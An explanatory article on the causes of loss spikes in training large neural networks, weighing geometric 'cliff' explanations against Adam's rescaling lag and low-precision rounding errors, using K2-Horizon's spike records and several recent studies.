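A cliff is a place in weight space, so if one causes a loss spike, restarting from weights saved just before the spike should usually reproduce it, and a sufficiently different path through weight space should avoid it. The gradient norm should also rise at the foot of the cliff, though this may happen only just before the spike. In the one-unit recurrent network, the gradient is −660 on the cliff wall and only 0.15 at a distance of 0.01 from it.

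Clipping should help too, because it caps the step that a steep slope can cause, but this prediction is much weaker for AdamW than for plain SGD. Suppose the recent gradients for a weight are negligible and the next gradient, g, is very large. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam's running average of the gradient becomes 0.1g, and its average of the squared gradient becomes 0.05g². The weight moves by 0.1η/√0.05, or 0.45η, however large g is. Momentum keeps moving the weight over the following steps, bringing the total to about 5.8η. An AdamW run can still reach a cliff, but a single steep gradient can't move the weights far, with or without clipping.

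### The spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* includes an unusually detailed record of spikes. Its flagship model has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The K2 team trained it with AdamW, using the settings above, a clipping threshold of 1 and batches of about 34 million tokens. After warm-up, the learning rate stayed at its peak of 0.00014. Training had two phases with different mixes of data, the first lasting 210,000 steps and the second 240,000.

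The team counted a spike episode whenever the loss rose above its running median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. They included episodes on the path to the final model and on the branches they discarded when they went back to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback here means going back further than the latest checkpoint.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Episodes on kept path | Episodes on discarded branches | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
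|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008, then decaying | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 0.0004 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

Most of the flagship's spikes were brief. On the kept path of phase 1, half lasted four steps or fewer, and a fairly typical one raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. One severe spike, which began at step 84,114, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back about 2,500 steps, to step 82,001, and the new run passed the same point without trouble.

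The total of 184 discarded episodes in phase 1 includes every replay of a spike, so there were fewer than 184 separate spikes. The team restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times.

### Do the spikes belong to a place?

Those repeated restarts are the closest thing in the record to a test of whether spikes depend on location. The first spike in this stretch raised the loss from roughly 0.9 to 18 around step 199,555, and the team went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Across ten such restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 finally got the run past this point. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520, and the last of these required another rollback, to step 200,000.

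This is roughly what one would expect if the weights at step 199,500 were already heading for a cliff. Assuming the replays used the same batches in the same order, the data alone did not cause the spike, because the same data caused no spike after the deeper rollback. However, a checkpoint stores Adam's running averages as well as the weights, and almost any cause that depends on the state of the run would repeat from the same starting point. The replays are therefore much stronger evidence against a random hardware fault than for a cliff. The further spikes also suggest that the run had become generally unstable, rather than that it had met a single cliff.

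Engineers had seen a similar pattern in Google's language model PaLM in 2022. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that PaLM's developers reduced spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches where the loss had spiked. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers also replayed those batches from different checkpoints and saw no spikes. Bad data alone therefore did not explain the spikes. In PaLM, too, a spike needed both a particular batch and a particular state.

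Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tried automatic batch-skipping on a model with 162 million parameters. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, they skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state. This only postponed the spikes, and more followed soon afterwards, so the individual batches were at most the trigger.

Results from the smaller K2-Horizon models support the same conclusion. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches at every step and with the same peak learning rate, yet the 3.7B model had nearly seven times as many episodes. The comparison cannot identify the cause, because the architectures differ in several ways and episodes are counted relative to each run's own noise. But the data alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

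### Warning and protection

The K2 team estimated how well the gradient norm before clipping predicts a spike, after adjusting for recent spikes and restarts. Only the norm over the last ten steps was clearly predictive. In phase 1, each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference.

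This is a weak warning sign. On the kept path of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps. When the norm was two standard deviations above normal, the rate rose to roughly once every 700 steps. The K2 team point out that the late rise may be the beginning of the spike itself. A narrow cliff could produce such a short warning, but so could any other fast-growing instability, so the result is evidence against a long approach to a cliff but doesn't support a short one.

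Clipping was active on about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, but spikes still occurred. This would count against the cliff explanation if the optimizer were plain SGD, but it is little evidence either way with AdamW, which already limits the effect of a single large gradient. Without an unclipped run for comparison, it is also impossible to tell how many worse spikes clipping prevented.

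The timing of the spikes is consistent with the learning rate playing a role. In *K2-V2* (2025), the same institute's earlier model with 70 billion parameters, the learning rate decayed throughout training and the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The 0.9B model in the table also had a decaying rate, and its spikes were similarly concentrated early in training. The models trained at a constant rate kept spiking until late. The K2 team suggest that the constant rate is the reason, although they did not vary it within a single model. A lower η raises the stability threshold 2/η, so a geometric account predicts this pattern, but rival accounts predict it too.

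### Curvature that outgrows the step

Some spikes do come from the shape of the surface. In *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2024), small networks trained by full-batch gradient descent spiked when the sharpness passed 2/η and recovered once it fell back below. The networks included a tanh network with 20 hidden units and image classifiers trained on about 1,000 images. Training used no mini-batches or adaptive scaling, so neither could have caused the spikes.

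Li, Xu and Zhang reproduce the behaviour with the function

(50x + 200)·y² − x + 5

for x above −4. Along the valley floor, where y = 0, the loss falls as x increases. But the curvature across the valley is 100x + 400, so the descent leads into ever steeper terrain. With η = 0.002, the threshold is 1,000 and the run reaches it at x = 6. Beyond that point any small y grows at each step. When 50y² exceeds 1, the slope along x reverses and pushes the weights back towards the flatter part of the valley.

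This is closely related to the self-correcting oscillation at the edge of stability. The shape of the loss surface causes the spike, but that shape is a valley whose sides gradually steepen, with no cliff nearby.

### A spike on a perfect parabola

The loss can spike without any change in curvature if the optimizer changes its own step size. Bai and colleagues trained a single weight x on the loss x²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss for any η below 2. With Adam and a far smaller η, the loss fell steadily and then suddenly spiked.

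The cause is v, Adam's running average of the squared gradient. Without momentum, and ignoring the small constant in the denominator, each step is

x ← (1 − η/√v)·x

As x approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks and v shrinks after it. The effective learning rate η/√v therefore rises until it passes the threshold of 2. With momentum, the threshold becomes 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. In the experiments, the spikes began when η/√v reached about 38, regardless of η.

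Growing gradients enlarge v, which shortens the steps, so crossing the threshold would be harmless if v responded at once. But v averages over many past steps and responds late. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the run crossed the threshold at step 782, and v kept shrinking until step 845 even though the gradients were already growing. If √v falls by 0.5% per step for those 63 steps, the effective learning rate ends up 37% above the threshold. By then the oscillation has grown into a spike. When Bai and colleagues lowered β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v kept up with the gradient and the run only oscillated gently.

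In a network, the equivalent quantity is the curvature after dividing each direction by Adam's scale for that weight. Bai and colleagues found that the largest rescaled curvature crosses 2/η too early to mark the start of a spike. In a small network fitted to a smooth function, it crossed at step 179, but the loss rose only at step 184, when the rescaled curvature along the gradient also crossed 2/η. Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator from its default to 0.1 at that moment removed the spike.

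They then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on a synthetic reasoning task, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and parts of the attention layers shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step. This factor equals β₂, so new gradients were contributing almost nothing to v. The curvature along the gradient stayed above the threshold for three consecutive measurements at those seven spikes and at no other time. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 largely prevented the spikes. In a model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, lower values of β₂ also made spikes less frequent.

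Changing β₂ does not change the loss surface, so this is good evidence that the surface alone does not produce these spikes. But it also sends the weights along a different path, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the surface's geometry and Adam's rescaling probably act together in large models. They proved their account only for a single weight, and most of their curvature measurements used full-batch gradients.

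Adam's lag is a less convincing explanation for K2-Horizon, which already used the usual remedy, a lower β₂ of 0.95. At that setting, old gradients decay from v about 50 times as fast as at 0.999. The lag may still matter, since many of the flagship's spikes lasted only a few steps.

### Logits that drift upwards

The logits from a language model's last layer can grow to extreme values before a training run fails. PaLM's developers introduced a penalty against this growth called z-loss, which is a small constant times the square of the logarithm of the logits' summed exponentials.

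Yet the part of this growth shared by all the logits should make no difference, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 1,000 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities and the gradients that reach the rest of the network unchanged.

Adam causes such a common shift. For any training example, the gradients with respect to the logits add up to zero, because the probabilities and the target both add up to 1. Plain SGD's updates to the last layer keep this zero sum, but Adam's do not, because Adam rescales each entry separately. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. An SGD step leaves their average weight unchanged. If Adam gave all three steps the same length η, one weight would fall by η and the other two would rise by η, so the average would rise by η/3. Over many steps, this makes the average logit drift.

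Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues argue that rounding makes the drift dangerous. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16) keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Logits of 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both gives −1,025 and −1,024. Both round to −1,024, which permanently erases the difference between them, so the model assigns 50% to each.

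To test this, they trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered the best use of computation for that size. They changed only the precision of the last layer. "Mixed" precision keeps the weights in 32 bits and rounds them to BF16 for each calculation, while "pure" BF16 also stores the last layer's weights and optimizer averages in 16 bits. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the loss rose late in training and stayed up:

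| Last layer | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed BF16 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pure BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs remained stable to the end. In the lower-precision runs, the rounding error in the logits rose by orders of magnitude before each failure.

An even more telling intervention subtracted the average output weight vector after every step. In exact arithmetic, without weight decay, this changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so it cannot move the run away from a cliff. But in mixed precision it prevented the failure in all five runs, as did z-loss.

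Replacing AdamW with SGD on only the last layer had the same effect. The SGD used a momentum coefficient of 0.99 and a separately tuned learning rate. It was safer here than AdamW because it doesn't rescale the gradients that have to cancel. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues compared the methods at 404 million parameters over 96 billion tokens. The SGD layer stayed stable even at the largest learning rate, where every variant of AdamW they had tuned for the last layer failed. With pure BF16, SGD also prevented the late failure but learned noticeably more slowly.

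These learning rates are very high. Every mixed-precision run failed at η = 0.1, about 700 times K2-Horizon's rate, and none failed at 0.01. Researchers often use high rates to provoke behavior in small models that might occur in large ones, but Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger models under normal settings.

### Sudden spikes at the output

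The same study also covers sudden, usually temporary spikes, which rounding has not been shown to cause. They appeared in models whose normalization layers had no adjustable scale. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues added one, these spikes disappeared in all five matched pairs of runs.

At the peak of one such spike, the worst prediction came after a text ending in "Command", where the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model assigned a logit of 782 to an unrelated word ending, and the loss on "ery" was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well overall.

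The average logit swings sharply during these spikes, and the remedies for late divergence often suppress them. In a model with 404 million parameters, AdamW failed at all four learning rates tested, from 0.175 to 0.3, while training the output layer using SGD with momentum 0.99 was stable at all four. This suggests that the instability arises in the output layer, but it doesn't single out rounding as the cause. The network's output is very sensitive to its input here, and it could be similarly sensitive to its weights.

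### Gradients that are not slopes

Rounding can also corrupt the gradient itself, and then a huge gradient norm is not evidence that the loss surface is steep. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found this when training a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. They computed attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens against each other, with a widely used program called FlashAttention-3. Training went well for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold and the loss drifted upwards, ending 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention.

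Nearly all of the apparent steepness in this run was numerical error, although the loss curve and gradient norm alone are consistent with a slow climb onto a cliff. Chen, Dong and colleagues froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of two attention layers in 32-bit precision. The weights, outputs and loss stayed exactly the same, but the gradient norm fell by more than a factor of 100.

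Part of the error arises because rounding upsets another balance, this one among the gradients for the attention scores. Attention scores each earlier token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The gradients for the scores must therefore sum to zero, so any component shared by all the keys cancels in the query's gradient. In one of their examples, four keys share a first coordinate of 65,536, and the score gradients are 1 + 3/1,024, −1, −3/1,024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first of these to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1,024. After multiplication by 65,536 and the usual scaling factor, here 1/8, the query's gradient has a first coordinate of −24 instead of 0.

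In Chen, Dong and colleagues' runs, rounding error drove the growth of the attention logits, the scores before the softmax, and the larger keys in turn enlarged the error. Researchers had previously treated logit growth as a cause of instability in the model or its optimizer. A partial repair to the program kept the loss stable but left typical scores in the affected layers at 40,000 to 50,000, compared with under 10 in runs with accurate gradients. Restoring the zero sum in the backward pass prevented the growth and gave the same final loss as 32-bit attention, though each step took 4.7% longer.

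In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a loss explosion under low-precision flash attention to rounding errors that were biased in one direction and accumulated in the weights. A small change that reduced the bias stabilized training.

The spikes that follow Softmax Collapse, the rounding error in overconfident classifiers, also have a numerical cause. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that computing only the loss in 64 bits eliminates them. Softmax Collapse is a different error from the one in drifting logits. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tried the corrected softmax of Barron and colleagues on their late failures. With it, no mixed-precision run failed before the end of training, but all five pure BF16 runs still failed before then, though later than without it.

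### Which spikes look geometric

Varying numerical precision is a particularly clean test because it leaves the mathematical loss surface unchanged. If higher precision removes a failure, the surface alone was not sufficient to cause it. By that standard, several well-studied kinds of failure are numerical, and none of the experiments with AdamW has isolated a cliff.

| Kind of spike or failure | Change that prevents it | Likely cause |
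|---|---|---|
| Small networks, full-batch gradient descent | a lower learning rate | geometric: a valley that sharpens |
| Adam with β₂ near 1, up to 187M parameters | a lower β₂ | slow rescaling combined with ordinary curvature |
| Late divergence at the output, 28M parameters | a 32-bit last layer | numerical |
| Late gradient growth in attention, 450M parameters | accurate attention gradients | numerical |
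| Overconfident small classifiers | a 64-bit loss calculation | numerical |
| Sudden output spikes, 162M parameters | adjustable normalization | undecided |
| PaLM and K2-Horizon | a deeper rollback or different batches | undecided |

The loss surge in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections is the best candidate for a spike caused by a cliff in a large model. A long product of matrices had grown very large, as in recurrent networks with cliffs, and keeping the product small removed the surge. But the fix changed the architecture, and a large product also amplifies rounding errors, so it is not certain that a cliff caused the surge.

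Engineers could test the cliff explanation directly on K2-Horizon if they had a checkpoint from which a spike reliably recurs. They could recompute the gradient just before the spike in higher precision, average it over many other batches, and restart training with Adam's averages reset. If a cliff caused the spike, the gradient would remain large in the first two tests. If the spike vanished after the reset alone, Adam's averages would be the more likely cause.
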